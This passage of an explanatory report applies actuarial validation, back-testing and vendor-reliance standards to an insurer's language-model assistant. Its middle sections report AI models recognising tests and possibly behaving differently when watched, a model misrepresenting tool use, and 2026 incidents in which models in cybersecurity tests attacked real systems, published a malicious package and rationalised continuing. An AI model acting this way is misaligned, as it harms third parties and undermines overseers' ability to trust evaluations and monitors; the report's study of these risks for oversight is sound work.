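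An actuary might reasonably argue that this meets the American standard of understanding a model's important aspects and known weaknesses. The British requirement, which is worded as a "must", would be harder to meet if the assistant's work were technical actuarial work, because the explanatory tools for language models do not yet give reliable answers to the questions in Example 7.

The insurer can still use its test results if it limits the assistant to the kinds of question it has tested. The assistant has to quote a clause in every answer about cover, so software can check that clause against a list of tested clauses and pass the conversation to staff if the clause is not listed. The e-bike exclusion would stay off the list until somebody had tested it. This check would not catch a tested clause applied to facts the tests did not include, such as a leaking heat pump, so staff would still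 have to look for those cases in real conversations.

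## Comparing test results with what happens in use

Once a model is in use, its owner can compare its predictions with what happened, which actuaries call back-testing. Article 242 of the Solvency II rules, published by EIOPA, requires European insurers to test an internal model's results and key assumptions against experience at least once a year. They must test single outputs as well as totals, and find the reason for any significant divergence. The home insurer could back-test its assistant too, but it would have more trouble finding out what happened, and a language model may behave differently in use than in tests.

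### Actual against expected

A back-test can begin with old data. At the end of 2024, the insurer's actuary knew that total payments for damage from 2023 had grown from £4.0 million to £6.0 million in their second year. The chain ladder would have predicted the same 50% growth for damage from 2024, from £5.0 million to £7.5 million, and this would have been correct. But one correct prediction is weak evidence, and this one did not reveal that the claims department had begun to pay new claims faster.

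A year later, the actuary can compare the payments made in 2026 with the ones the model predicted. The usual measure is actual divided by expected, or A/E. Suppose the figures, in millions of pounds, are:

| Year of damage | Expected payments in 2026 | Actual payments | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 104% |
| 2025 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 80% |
| Total | 3.75 | 3.18 | 85% |

The breakdown shows that the difference comes from damage in 2025, so the actuary looks at the new staff. If they paid £0.4 million of the 2025 total early, only the other £5.6 million follows the old pattern. That pattern would bring total payments to £8.4 million by the end of 2026, leaving exactly £2.4 million to pay during the year. The original reserve was therefore £0.66 million too large, but the insurer has no reason to cut its premiums. A manager who saw only the total might conclude that claims had become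 cheaper.

A model can also be accurate in total only because its errors cancel out. In Example 6 of the FRC's guidance, a practitioner tests a motor pricing model on hold-out data and compares actual with predicted claims for each sub-group of customers. The model is accurate overall, but for some factors it predicts too much for one sub-group and too little for another. If it predicted £5 million for each of two groups whose claims came to £5.75 million and £4.25 million, the A/E ratios would be 115 and 85 per cent, but the overall ratio would be 100 per cent. The practitioner can accept the difference, adjust the output, or rebuild the model with different factors, and has to record the reasoning because removing a bias may reduce overall accuracy.

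Article 242 also requires a comparison with the insurer's profit and loss attribution, which divides the year's result among its causes, to see whether the risks in the model explain the result. Suppose the large insurer's model covers storms and reserves, with a combined standard deviation of £10 million, and the year's result is £20 million worse than expected. The model predicts a year at least that bad about once in 44 years, so the total could just be bad luck. But if storms account for £6 million of the shortfall, reserves for £4 million and a computer failure for £10 million, half the shortfall came from a risk that the model leaves out.

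### Long-term care insurance

Back-testing works only if actual results arrive in time to act on them. American long-term care insurance, which pays for help at home or in a nursing home, shows what can happen when they arrive too late. Customers typically buy it in their fifties and may not claim for decades. If a customer lapses, meaning they stop paying and give up the cover, the insurer keeps the earlier premiums and usually never pays a claim, so assuming a high lapse rate makes the insurance look cheap to provide.

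When insurers launched these policies in the 1980s and 1990s, they had no lapse records for them and often borrowed rates from other kinds of insurance, as the American Academy of Actuaries (2016) explains in *Understanding Premium Rate Increases on Private Long-Term Care Insurance Policyholders*. Eaton (2016), in *Long-Term Care Insurance*, reports the average rates that six insurers assumed when they set prices:

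| | Priced in 2000 | Priced in 2007 | Priced in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed lapse rate in a policy's first year | 8.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Assumed long-run lapse rate | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Measured lapse rates fell too. The Society of Actuaries found an overall rate of 5.2 per cent for 2002 to 2004 and 3.8 per cent for 2005 to 2007, and its *U.S. Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency* (2016) gives 3.6 per cent for 2008 to 2011. These figures are higher than the long-run assumptions partly because they include new policies, which customers drop more often. Eaton says actual lapse rates were significantly lower than insurers had anticipated. The best indication of the true long-run rate is probably the 0.7 per cent that insurers assumed in 2014, after seeing actual lapses.

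A difference of 2.1 percentage points in the annual lapse rate has a large effect over time because it compounds. If 2.8 per cent of customers lapse each year, 492 of an initial 1,000 remain after 25 years, leaving deaths aside. If 0.7 per cent lapse, 839 remain, so about 70 per cent more people reach the ages when they are likely to claim.

Early results could also be misleading. In 2006 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that in its first three years the long-term care insurance programme for federal employees had paid only 39 per cent of the claims it had projected per member. GAO rightly warned that it was too early to judge, because most claims would come many years later. In 2009 about 146,000 members, two thirds of the total, learned that their premiums would rise by up to 25 per cent (ThinkAdvisor, 2011). GAO later attributed the increase to members keeping their cover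 more often, living longer and making more claims than expected (McKnight's, *GAO Federal Long-Term Care Insurance Report*).

Across the industry, insurers raised premiums on existing policies by 25 to 100 per cent in a single year. By 2014 a new policy cost 215 per cent of the 2000 price. Virginia alone has approved 149 increases since 2014, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Birth of LTCi*. Next Avenue's *New Ideas to Make Long-Term Care Insurance Cheaper and Better* reports that only about a dozen companies still sold long-term care insurance, down from over 100 some 20 years earlier. Some had become insolvent (Elevance Health's *Protecting Consumers and Medicaid from Catastrophic Long-Term Care Costs*). Lapses, falling interest rates and higher than expected care costs all contributed to these problems.

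Better statistics at the time would not have been enough. Eaton built a model to estimate, without hindsight, how likely a premium increase was for policies priced in 2000, and got 40 per cent. The model treats the lapse rate as uncertain, with a distribution centred on 2.8 per cent, but the standard deviation works out at only about 0.4 percentage points. The 0.7 per cent that insurers later assumed is therefore more than five standard deviations away. The distribution covers the uncertainty from having too little data but leaves out the possibility that the data describe the wrong kind of customer.

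The American Academy of Actuaries adds that delaying a premium increase makes it larger, because customers have fewer years to pay it. Insurers could have acted on lapses sooner than on claims, since people drop policies years before they would need care. The equivalent for the assistant is to count wrong replies, which somebody can check the same day, instead of waiting for customers to lose money.

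### Who notices a wrong reply

Even actuaries' records of what happened contain errors. *Individual Long-Term Care Policy Persistency* (Shaughnessy and Tewksbury, 2021) found signs that companies had recorded some deaths as lapses, especially in the earlier years of their data. A company does eventually notice that a customer has stopped paying, but nobody notices an assistant's false promise of cover until somebody compares the reply with the policy.

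Complaints reveal only some of the assistant's false promises. Suppose it makes 12 in a month. Eight customers never act on them, four have a claim refused, and three of those four mention the assistant when they complain. A manager who relied on complaints would count three. The language model that judges the assistant's replies should flag about 11 of the 12, if it really catches 95 per cent.

The insurer can use the complaints to check the judge's 95 per cent catch rate, which was hard to measure before launch. If complaints reveal 36 false promises over a year and the judge had flagged 27 of them, the judge probably catches nearer 75 per cent of false promises. The estimate is rough, because the false promises people complain about may be easier or harder for the judge to spot than the rest.

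False denials rarely lead to complaints, so claims handlers have to look for them by checking a random sample of the conversations in which the assistant said no.

A developer can keep every conversation and still miss failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then searched 481 million records, using software to flag 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to review, and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

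### Forecasts made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues ran something close to an actuarial back-test on ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used another language model to count misbehaviour in the replies, such as deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, they used the same grading model to count the same misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

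Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. (That comparison covers only the categories that the older tests measure.)

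For GPT-5.4, forecasts from replayed conversations were more accurate in 11 of 20 categories than a forecast of no change, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so the method is most useful when rates have changed substantially, which an insurer cannot know in advance.

The worst forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, an A/E of about 2,100 per cent. Williams and colleagues think the main cause was that their simulation did not match the system people used. With a perfect match, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. An insurer that replays conversations should therefore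 run them through the real search and lookup tools.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so the two could agree even if the grader cannot detect some misbehaviour. The study also left out traffic from businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, and the insurer's assistant would be one of those products.

Outsiders can use public conversations instead, but their forecasts will be less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the time. WildChat would be even less useful to a home insurer, whose own call transcripts are much closer to what its customers will ask.

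### A model that can recognise a test

A mortality table lists the chance of dying at each age, and checking the table doesn't change those chances. People don't react to the validation because they never see it, though they do react to premiums. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that healthier customers may be the ones who drop their cover after an increase. A language model, by contrast, receives each test question as input, so it may recognise the test and answer differently. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

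In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. They report the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, where 0.5 would be guessing. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Models released since then may well do better.

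The method affects the scores. A set of questions that works well on one model can understate another model's score by up to 0.08. Scores also varied with which model had written the replies in the real conversations. This explained 11 per cent of the variation, when it should have explained none. Li and colleagues corrected for both effects, but they had to assume that the models answered honestly.

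Williams and colleagues found a sharper difference with GPT-5.2, which classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The replayed conversations looked much more like real use.

Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. However, they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal activations linked to test awareness and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. Developers already discard some results because of test awareness. Anthropic withheld the full results of a test involving blackmail and attempted murder from its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the published report on that model (quoted in Willison, 2025). The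 model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because more questions of the same kind only make the estimate of the test rate more precise. Suppose the assistant makes 5 false promises per million replies when it recognises a test and 50 when it does not. If it recognises 99 per cent of test questions, the measured rate will be 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50, or about 5.5 per million, well within the limit of ten. If it also mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be about 48 per million.

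Nobody has shown that models answer questions about washing machines more carefully in tests than in use, and any such effect may be small. The insurer can cheaply reduce the risk of a difference by sending past customers' messages through its own website from test accounts that look like ordinary policyholders' accounts. The assistant then receives the same instructions, tools and customer details as it would in use.

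### The cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In four incidents in 2026, models did real damage during tests they had been told were simulations, whereas the usual worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

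Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, although it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but when Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

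Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote when it first said that they seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, but other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it pursued its task recklessly.

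There were other cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported an escape from a test environment nine days earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident with Mythos 5, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

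Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30 per cent figure may therefore overstate how often they would act this way in reality, but a safe test cannot confirm this because any safe test is a simulation. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

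The models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is also investigating itself, although it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to the records. A home insurance assistant with two search tools could not do anything comparable, but one finding still applies to it. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. The insurer's judge should therefore see only the customer's question, the reply and the policy, so that the assistant's reasoning cannot influence the verdict.

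### A monitoring plan for the assistant

In two of its worked examples, the FRC describes monitoring for models that use neural networks. The practitioner sets an acceptable range for the output and flags results that are too high or too low. Other triggers stop the model from updating itself or start a full review. Frequent reports show trends overall and by category. The insurer can adapt this to the limits in its purpose statement, again assuming a million conversations a month:

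| What the insurer monitors | How | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promises | Handlers read every reply the judge flags, daily | Three confirmed in a day | Look for a shared cause that day |
| False promises | The same | More than ten in a month | Suspend answers about cover until someone finds the cause |
| False denials | Handlers check 3,000 random denials a month | Eight or more wrong | Send all denials to staff before the customer sees them |
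| Answers to excluded questions | Handlers check 3,000 random conversations a month | Eight or more | Tighten the instructions and test again |
| Needless handovers | Staff mark each one they receive | Over 10% of conversations, overall or in any group | Find the cause, but keep the assistant running |
| The judge | Handlers add 20 false promises to its queue each week | It misses four or more | Have handlers read a larger random sample until somebody repairs it |
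| Mix of questions | Software counts topics each week | A topic's share doubles | Write new test questions on that topic |

Staff still contact the customer after every confirmed false promise, whether or not it sets off a trigger. While answers about cover are suspended, customers get the menu of prewritten answers.

The trigger of more than ten false promises a month is fairly reliable. An assistant that averages five a month would set it off by chance about once in six years, and one that averages 20 would set it off in 99 months out of 100. One that averages ten would be suspended in about five months out of twelve, so the insurer needs an assistant that averages well below ten. The daily trigger would catch the outdated policy wording on its first day, when the assistant would make about 67 false promises.

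Sampling gives a weaker check on false denials. If the assistant denies cover in 100,000 conversations a month, the limit of 100 false denials is one in 1,000, so at that rate a sample of 3,000 denials should contain about three false ones. The trigger of eight would rarely go off by chance, but if the true rate tripled, it would go off in only about two months out of three. The insurer could lower the trigger, which would cause more false alarms, or pay handlers to read more denials.

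The handover figures need the same breakdown as Example 6. Suppose tests led the insurer to expect needless handovers in 8 per cent of conversations, whatever the customer's age:

| Customers | Conversations | Expected handovers | Actual | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 70 | 900,000 | 72,000 | 67,500 | 94% |
| 70 and over | 100,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 175% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 80,000 | 81,500 | 102% |

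The total is almost exactly as forecast and within the 10 per cent limit, but the rate for older customers is 14 per cent. The insurer might find that these customers write longer messages about several problems at once, and that most of its test questions were about a single problem.

Language model testing can also borrow from profit and loss attribution by tracing every confirmed false promise to a cause. If a month's total of eight false promises is within the limit, but five had causes that no test covered, the tests are missing something important. Rates of misbehaviour can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions may explain some of that.

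Some outcomes will still take years to appear. A customer who declines optional cover because the assistant said she already had it may discover the mistake only when her fence blows down. The insurer should keep each customer's conversations for as long as they hold a policy. When a handler refuses a claim, they should look up what the assistant told that customer and add any false promise to the record.

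## Relying on a model built by someone else

A supplier trained the language model behind the home insurer's assistant. The insurer can test the assistant and watch it in use, but it cannot see the training text, the weights or most of the supplier's own tests. Actuaries who use hurricane and earthquake models have long been in a similar position.

### What actuaries owe when they did not build the model

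The first American standard for actuaries who rely on a model built by someone else was ASOP No. 38, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*. The Actuarial Standards Board later approved a version for all areas of practice, called *Catastrophe Modeling*, and ASOP No. 56 now covers bought and borrowed models of every kind.

Under section 3.4 of ASOP No. 56, actuaries who can find out little about someone else's model should disclose how far they rely on it. They should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what the developer built it for, how it works in general, what its major sensitivities and dependencies are, and where it is strong or weak. The rest of the standard applies as far as is practical, so an actuary who buys a model still has to test it.

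Under Section 3.5, an actuary may consider whether the people behind a model are experts in the right field, how thoroughly other experts have reviewed the model and where they disagree, whether it is certified under an industry or regulatory standard, and whether the science is likely to produce useful models for the purpose. A hurricane model can do well on every point because meteorologists and engineers build it, others in their fields can criticise it, and Florida has a procedure for accepting it.

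The assistant's model does much worse. Its developers are experts in training neural networks, and perhaps none of them has studied a home insurance policy. Outside evaluators have examined some language models, but often for dangerous capabilities. No standard certifies a model for explaining insurance cover, and no theory predicts how it will handle a new exclusion. The actuary only "may consider" these points, so doing poorly on them does not rule out relying on the model. But the actuary should disclose the extent of the reliance, and a board that reads the disclosure can decide whether it is comfortable with that reliance.

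In Britain, an actuary who uses a bought model is still responsible for its fitness. In one of the FRC's examples, a practitioner builds a model that generates economic scenarios, and a client uses it to cost the guarantees in a new product. The practitioner has to comply with TAS 100 for the model. The client's separate duty to the committee that will set the price includes ensuring that the model is fit for purpose. The client can use judgement about how much to rely on the practitioner's compliance. Actuaries who use open-source code have nobody to share the duty with, and the same would presumably be true of people who use a language model that anyone can download.

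The duty changes if the actuary receives only a model's output. Suppose the claims department uses a language model to sort claims into burst pipes and leaking appliances, and the actuary puts the totals into a reserving model. By the FRC's reasoning, the actuary must ensure the totals are accurate, complete and appropriate as data, but is not responsible for the language model. The claims department would be responsible for it only if sorting claims were technical actuarial work, which it probably is not. A language model could therefore affect an insurer's reserves without anyone being responsible for the model under the actuarial standard.

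The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but says the principles of model risk management still apply. Under its guidance, sound practice is to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, then monitor whether the model stays accurate. A bank that customises the model should also document, justify and evaluate the changes. The guidance does not cover generative AI, but this advice suits the assistant well because the insurer has added its own instructions, search tools and policy wording to the supplier's model.

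### How Florida reviews private hurricane models

Few home insurers could properly check a hurricane model on their own, so Florida does much of the checking for them. In 1995 its legislature created a commission of experts to judge the models used to set home insurance premiums and resolve actuaries' disagreements about them. Under the section of the Florida Statutes titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, insurers that file their premiums with the state must use methods or models the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not modify or adjust them.

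The statute specifies who fills each of the commission's twelve seats:

- Six belong to people with a role in Florida's insurance or emergency systems. They are the insurance consumer advocate, an actuary from the state regulator, the director of emergency management, the head of Citizens (the state-backed insurer), and two people connected with the state's hurricane catastrophe fund. The directors of emergency management and Citizens can send a delegate.
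- Five belong to an insurer's actuary and to professors of insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and meteorology.
- One belongs to a structural engineer who teaches at a state university and knows how to protect buildings from wind.

Members are unpaid, and they depend heavily on a professional team of eleven specialists. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains 38 standards in six groups, which the commission revises every odd-numbered year:

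| Group | Number of standards | Some of the subjects |
|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Scope of the model, staff qualifications, use of AI |
| Meteorological | 6 | Historical storms, wind fields, changes in a storm's intensity |
| Statistical | 6 | Fit to data, sensitivity, uncertainty, replication of known losses |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage to buildings and contents, protection against wind |
| Actuarial | 8 | Policy limits, deductibles, logical relationships to risk |
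| Computer and information | 10 | Tracing of changes, verification, security, AI in software engineering |

A modelling company first submits a response to each standard, including disclosures, completed forms (such as Form S-6, used for sensitivity tests) and certificates signed by experts in each field. The commission then looks for deficiencies and issues. A deficiency is missing documentation, such as a map of wind speeds that the company left out, and the company can correct it by sending the map. An issue is a doubt about whether the model is sound, for example because its storms seem to weaken too slowly over land. To resolve an issue, the company has to defend the model or change it.

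Next, the professional team visits the company. Each standard has a list of audit items, and the team works through them with the people who built the model, using material that the company would never publish. The team can return if it needs to verify more. Commission members may ask to attend, but they can only observe the team's work and must ask their own questions in separate meetings. Outside these visits, members, the team and the company may not contact one another directly about the commission's business.

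When the commission meets to decide, it first discusses trade secrets in private. Only members, staff, the professional team and the company's people may stay in the room. Staff check the microphones and telephone lines, and everyone but the company must hand over their notes before leaving. The commission records the session, but the recording is exempt from Florida's public records law. Members may vote only in the public part of the meeting, where they vote one by one and a court reporter transcribes the proceedings.

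A company whose model is not accepted can appeal to the commission. Acceptance expires, and insurers can then use the model in premium filings for only another 120 days. By November 2025 the commission had accepted models from six organisations under its 2023 standards. One of these models, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, is publicly funded, so the state can compare the private models with it.

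### What acceptance does not guarantee

An insurer using an accepted model may still fail to get its premiums approved, because the state's insurance regulator makes that decision. The commission's acceptance applies to only one version of a model, although the commission tries to accommodate routine updates.

Accepted models can also produce different results. The statute allows for this in flood insurance, where an insurer may base its premiums on a straight average of several models' results.

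Even decades of claims data cannot show reliably how likely the largest losses are. If a model correctly estimates the chance of a certain loss at 1 in 100 a year, thirty years of records will contain no such loss about 74 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰). If the true chance is 1 in 50, they will still contain none about 55 per cent of the time (0.98³⁰). A reviewer who finds no such loss can therefore hardly tell which figure is correct, and has to judge the model's meteorology and engineering instead.

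The ban on adjusting accepted models prevents an insurer from tweaking a model until it gives a convenient answer, but it also prevents an actuary who has found a fault from correcting it in a premium filing. The FRC, by contrast, lists adjustments outside the model as one of the ordinary ways to deal with a known limitation.

Some members also have an interest in the outcome. The head of Citizens, for example, can vote on models that affect what home insurers charge. The commission's rules treat general conflicts as inherent in the members' expertise, and bar a member from voting only when the member or someone close to them stands to gain or lose directly. Outsiders find this harder to accept because the closed sessions prevent them from examining all the evidence behind a vote.

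The empty seats are probably a bigger weakness. On 1 November 2025 five of the twelve were vacant, those of the insurer's actuary and the four professors. The seven remaining members were just enough for a quorum, so one absence could have prevented a vote. The vacancies included the seats for meteorology, statistics and computer system design, which left the commission even more dependent on its professional team.

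### What a similar review of language models would need

Florida's commission began by reviewing models of one peril. The legislature added flood in 2014, and the commission adopted flood standards in June 2017, after a committee had met monthly to develop them. It still reviews the two kinds of model separately. A commission for language models could not keep up if it needed three years for each use, because a manager can give a model a new use in a morning. It would do better to start by certifying models for a single use that has clear right answers, such as explaining home insurance policies, than to certify models in general.

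The commission would then have to decide what it was accepting. Florida can forbid insurers to alter a hurricane model, but insurers would have to alter a language model's set-up to give it instructions or policy wording. If 100 insurers used models from five suppliers, reviewing the five models, each with a standard set of instructions, would be more manageable than fully reviewing all 100 finished assistants. Each insurer would then need to run a shorter test after adding its own wording and tools, because an assistant built on an accepted model could still fetch last year's policy.

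Severe storms are rare, but hurricane modellers in Florida can compare their results with decades of claims. Almost none of the million conversations that the insurer's assistant has each month comes with a confirmed answer, so insurers would need to pool records of the false promises and false denials that their claims handlers had confirmed, together with the policy wording that applied.

They would also have to hide some of these cases from the suppliers, who might otherwise train on them. The company would still have secrets to protect from its competitors, as in Florida, but the commission would also have to keep secrets from the company. Google's confidential tests with outside evaluators suggest this is technically possible.

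An on-site visit would still be worthwhile, because a professional team could look at the supplier's training data records, internal test results and list of known faults, which a home insurer is unlikely to see. Florida's team can ask why a wind equation has a certain form and then check the explanation, but no engineer at the language model's supplier could point to the weights that deal with exclusions and justify them in the same way.

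Frequent model releases are another obstacle. Florida adopts new standards every two years, while the largest developers may release new models every month or two. If a review took six months and the supplier replaced its model every three, the supplier would have released two newer versions by the time the commission voted. The commission would have to run a fixed set of tests on each version within days, and use its slower visits to examine how the supplier trains and checks its models.

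Suppliers would also need a reason to take part. A hurricane modeller submits its model because Florida's insurers cannot otherwise use it in their premium filings. A language model supplier might rather lose its insurance customers than let a visiting team read its training records.

### What suppliers disclose now

An insurer that buys a language model today depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish. The main document is usually the system card, which an actuary can use to learn about the model's general strengths and weaknesses, as section 3.4 of ASOP No. 56 recommends. But the developer picks the tests and writes the report, and a card for a general-purpose model is unlikely to cover how often the model invents policy clauses.

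The EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model to give businesses that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers suppliers a way to comply. Those that sign it agree to fill in a standard form, keep it up to date, and answer further questions from these businesses, normally within 14 days. The form covers the model's intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the type and origin of its training data, though some entries are only for regulators.

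A British insurer would benefit directly only if it also offered the assistant in the EU. Even then, it would have to measure the model's error rate on a particular task and how much the model's answers change with the wording of a question, because the form has no entry for either. The code resembles the first stage of Florida's procedure, in which the company sends documents, but it includes no visit or vote.

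### What American insurance regulators propose

US state insurance regulators want information directly from vendors. In December 2025 a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings these regulators together, drafted a framework for all kinds of insurance. It would have required a vendor to register before insurers could use its models or data in work that directly affects consumers, including pricing, underwriting, claims and marketing.

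The draft received 23 comment letters, according to NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026). Many opposed compulsory registration because of its cost and its effect on innovation, and some questioned whether states had authority over vendors. At a meeting in February, Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned that vendors with many customers outside American insurance might be unwilling or unable to comply. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook argued that light registration would be little trouble, and that regulators should not narrow the scope before they knew where the risks were. Ellsworth was right that registering is easy, but Abbott's warning is particularly plausible for language model suppliers, whose insurance customers may bring in only a small part of their revenue.

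The working group's next draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is much narrower. Registration would be voluntary, and the first phase would cover only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. Registered vendors would document each model's purpose, assumptions, limitations and validation, and report material changes. If a vendor refused to give a regulator information about a model, the regulator could stop insurers in that state from using the model for pricing or underwriting. Insurers would remain fully responsible for complying with the law. The working group was still hearing comments on 12 August, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

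A senior leader at the vendor with technical expertise would also have to attest every year that its models comply with insurance law in each state where insurers use them for pricing and underwriting. A firm that builds pricing models for insurers might be able to sign that, but a general-purpose supplier could hardly do so honestly, because it does not know what each insurer has instructed the model to do.

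The assistant would fall outside this draft because it neither sets premiums nor decides whom to insure. Another NAIC project, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, could cover it, because examiners would question the insurer instead of the vendor. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes the supplement as a common set of questions for state examiners, not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Examiners ask about an AI system's purpose, data sources and training data, among other things. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, and the NAIC hoped to adopt the supplement at its autumn meeting. An American insurer with a similar assistant could easily describe its purpose, but would have to ask the vendor about the training data and might not get an answer.

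The arrangements differ most in who checks the information and what happens if a supplier withholds it:

| Arrangement | Who receives the information | Who checks it | If the supplier withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's hurricane review | The commission and its team, with part of it public | The team on site, then the commission | Insurers cannot use the model in premium filings |
| System card | Anyone | Nobody has to | Customers can complain or go elsewhere |
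| EU code and AI Act | Regulators and businesses that build on the model | Regulators can investigate | The supplier risks a fine under the Act |
| NAIC's July draft | State insurance regulators | Regulators, if they choose to | A state can bar the model from pricing and underwriting |

### A reliance statement for the assistant

No actuarial standard requires anyone to sign for the assistant, but the insurer's board could ask an actuary to do so before launch. Using the invented test results from earlier sections, the statement might read:

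> The assistant uses a language model that I did not build and whose internal workings I cannot examine. I have relied on the supplier for the model, and on its system card for a description of the model's training, strengths and limitations. I have not been able to verify that description. The supplier built the model for general use, but this statement concerns only its use to tell current home insurance policyholders what their policy covers, excludes and limits. I understand in general how the model produces text, but I cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. Testers asked the assistant 3,000 questions chosen at random from customers' questions, and it made no false promises of cover. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, so this test does not show that the assistant meets the board's limit of 1 in 100,000. In another test, testers removed the clause that provided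 the cover, and the assistant still promised cover in 36 of 480 cases. I advise the board not to launch the assistant until the insurer has corrected this fault and repeated the test. I relied on experienced claims handlers to decide which answers were correct. I know of no industry or regulatory body that has certified the model for this use. This statement applies to the versions of the model, instructions, search tools and policy wording listed in the appendix, and lapses if any of them changes.

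An actuary who relied on a hurricane model in Florida could replace much of this with the name of the accepted version and the date its acceptance expires. The actuary relying on the assistant has no such acceptance to cite. The last paragraph also works only if the supplier tells the insurer when it changes the model.

The board may ask the actuary to leave out the sentence about the limit of 1 in 100,000 because it makes a launch harder to defend. The actuary should refuse. When the board votes, it should know that even with the known fault repaired, it would be relying on daily checks that find false promises only after customers have received them.

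## Independent review and the documents it needs

The board cannot make an actuary delete the sentence about the limit, but it could look for another actuary who would leave it out. Rules on independent review, which cover who may judge a model and whom that person answers to, make this harder. They only work if the reviewer has records to read.

### How independent a reviewer has to be

The standards differ widely on this:

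| | Must there be a review? | How independent must the reviewer be? |
|---|---|---|
| ASOP No. 56 (US actuaries) | No, the actuary "may consider" one | The section asks only for another qualified professional |
| Solvency II, Article 241 (EU insurers) | Yes, of every part of an internal model | Free from the influence of those who develop and run the model |
| FRC guidance (UK actuaries) | Usually, in proportion to the risk | From review by the model's owner at very low risk to maximum independence at very high risk |
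| SR 26-2 (US banks) | No, the guidance is unenforceable | Independent enough to stay objective |

Article 241, in EIOPA's *Model validation process*, also requires the insurer to consider the responsibilities of employees who act as reviewers and whom they report to, as well as how outside reviewers are paid and what other work they do for the insurer. Suppose a consultancy charges the home insurer £40,000 to validate the assistant and earns £800,000 a year from building its other software. Even honest consultants may hesitate to fail a project that the board likes.

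The FRC describes the "three lines of defence" common in large firms. The people who build and run a model are the first line, a risk department that oversees them is the second, and internal audit oversees both. The second line usually does the validation. A small firm may have to validate a model within the team that built it.

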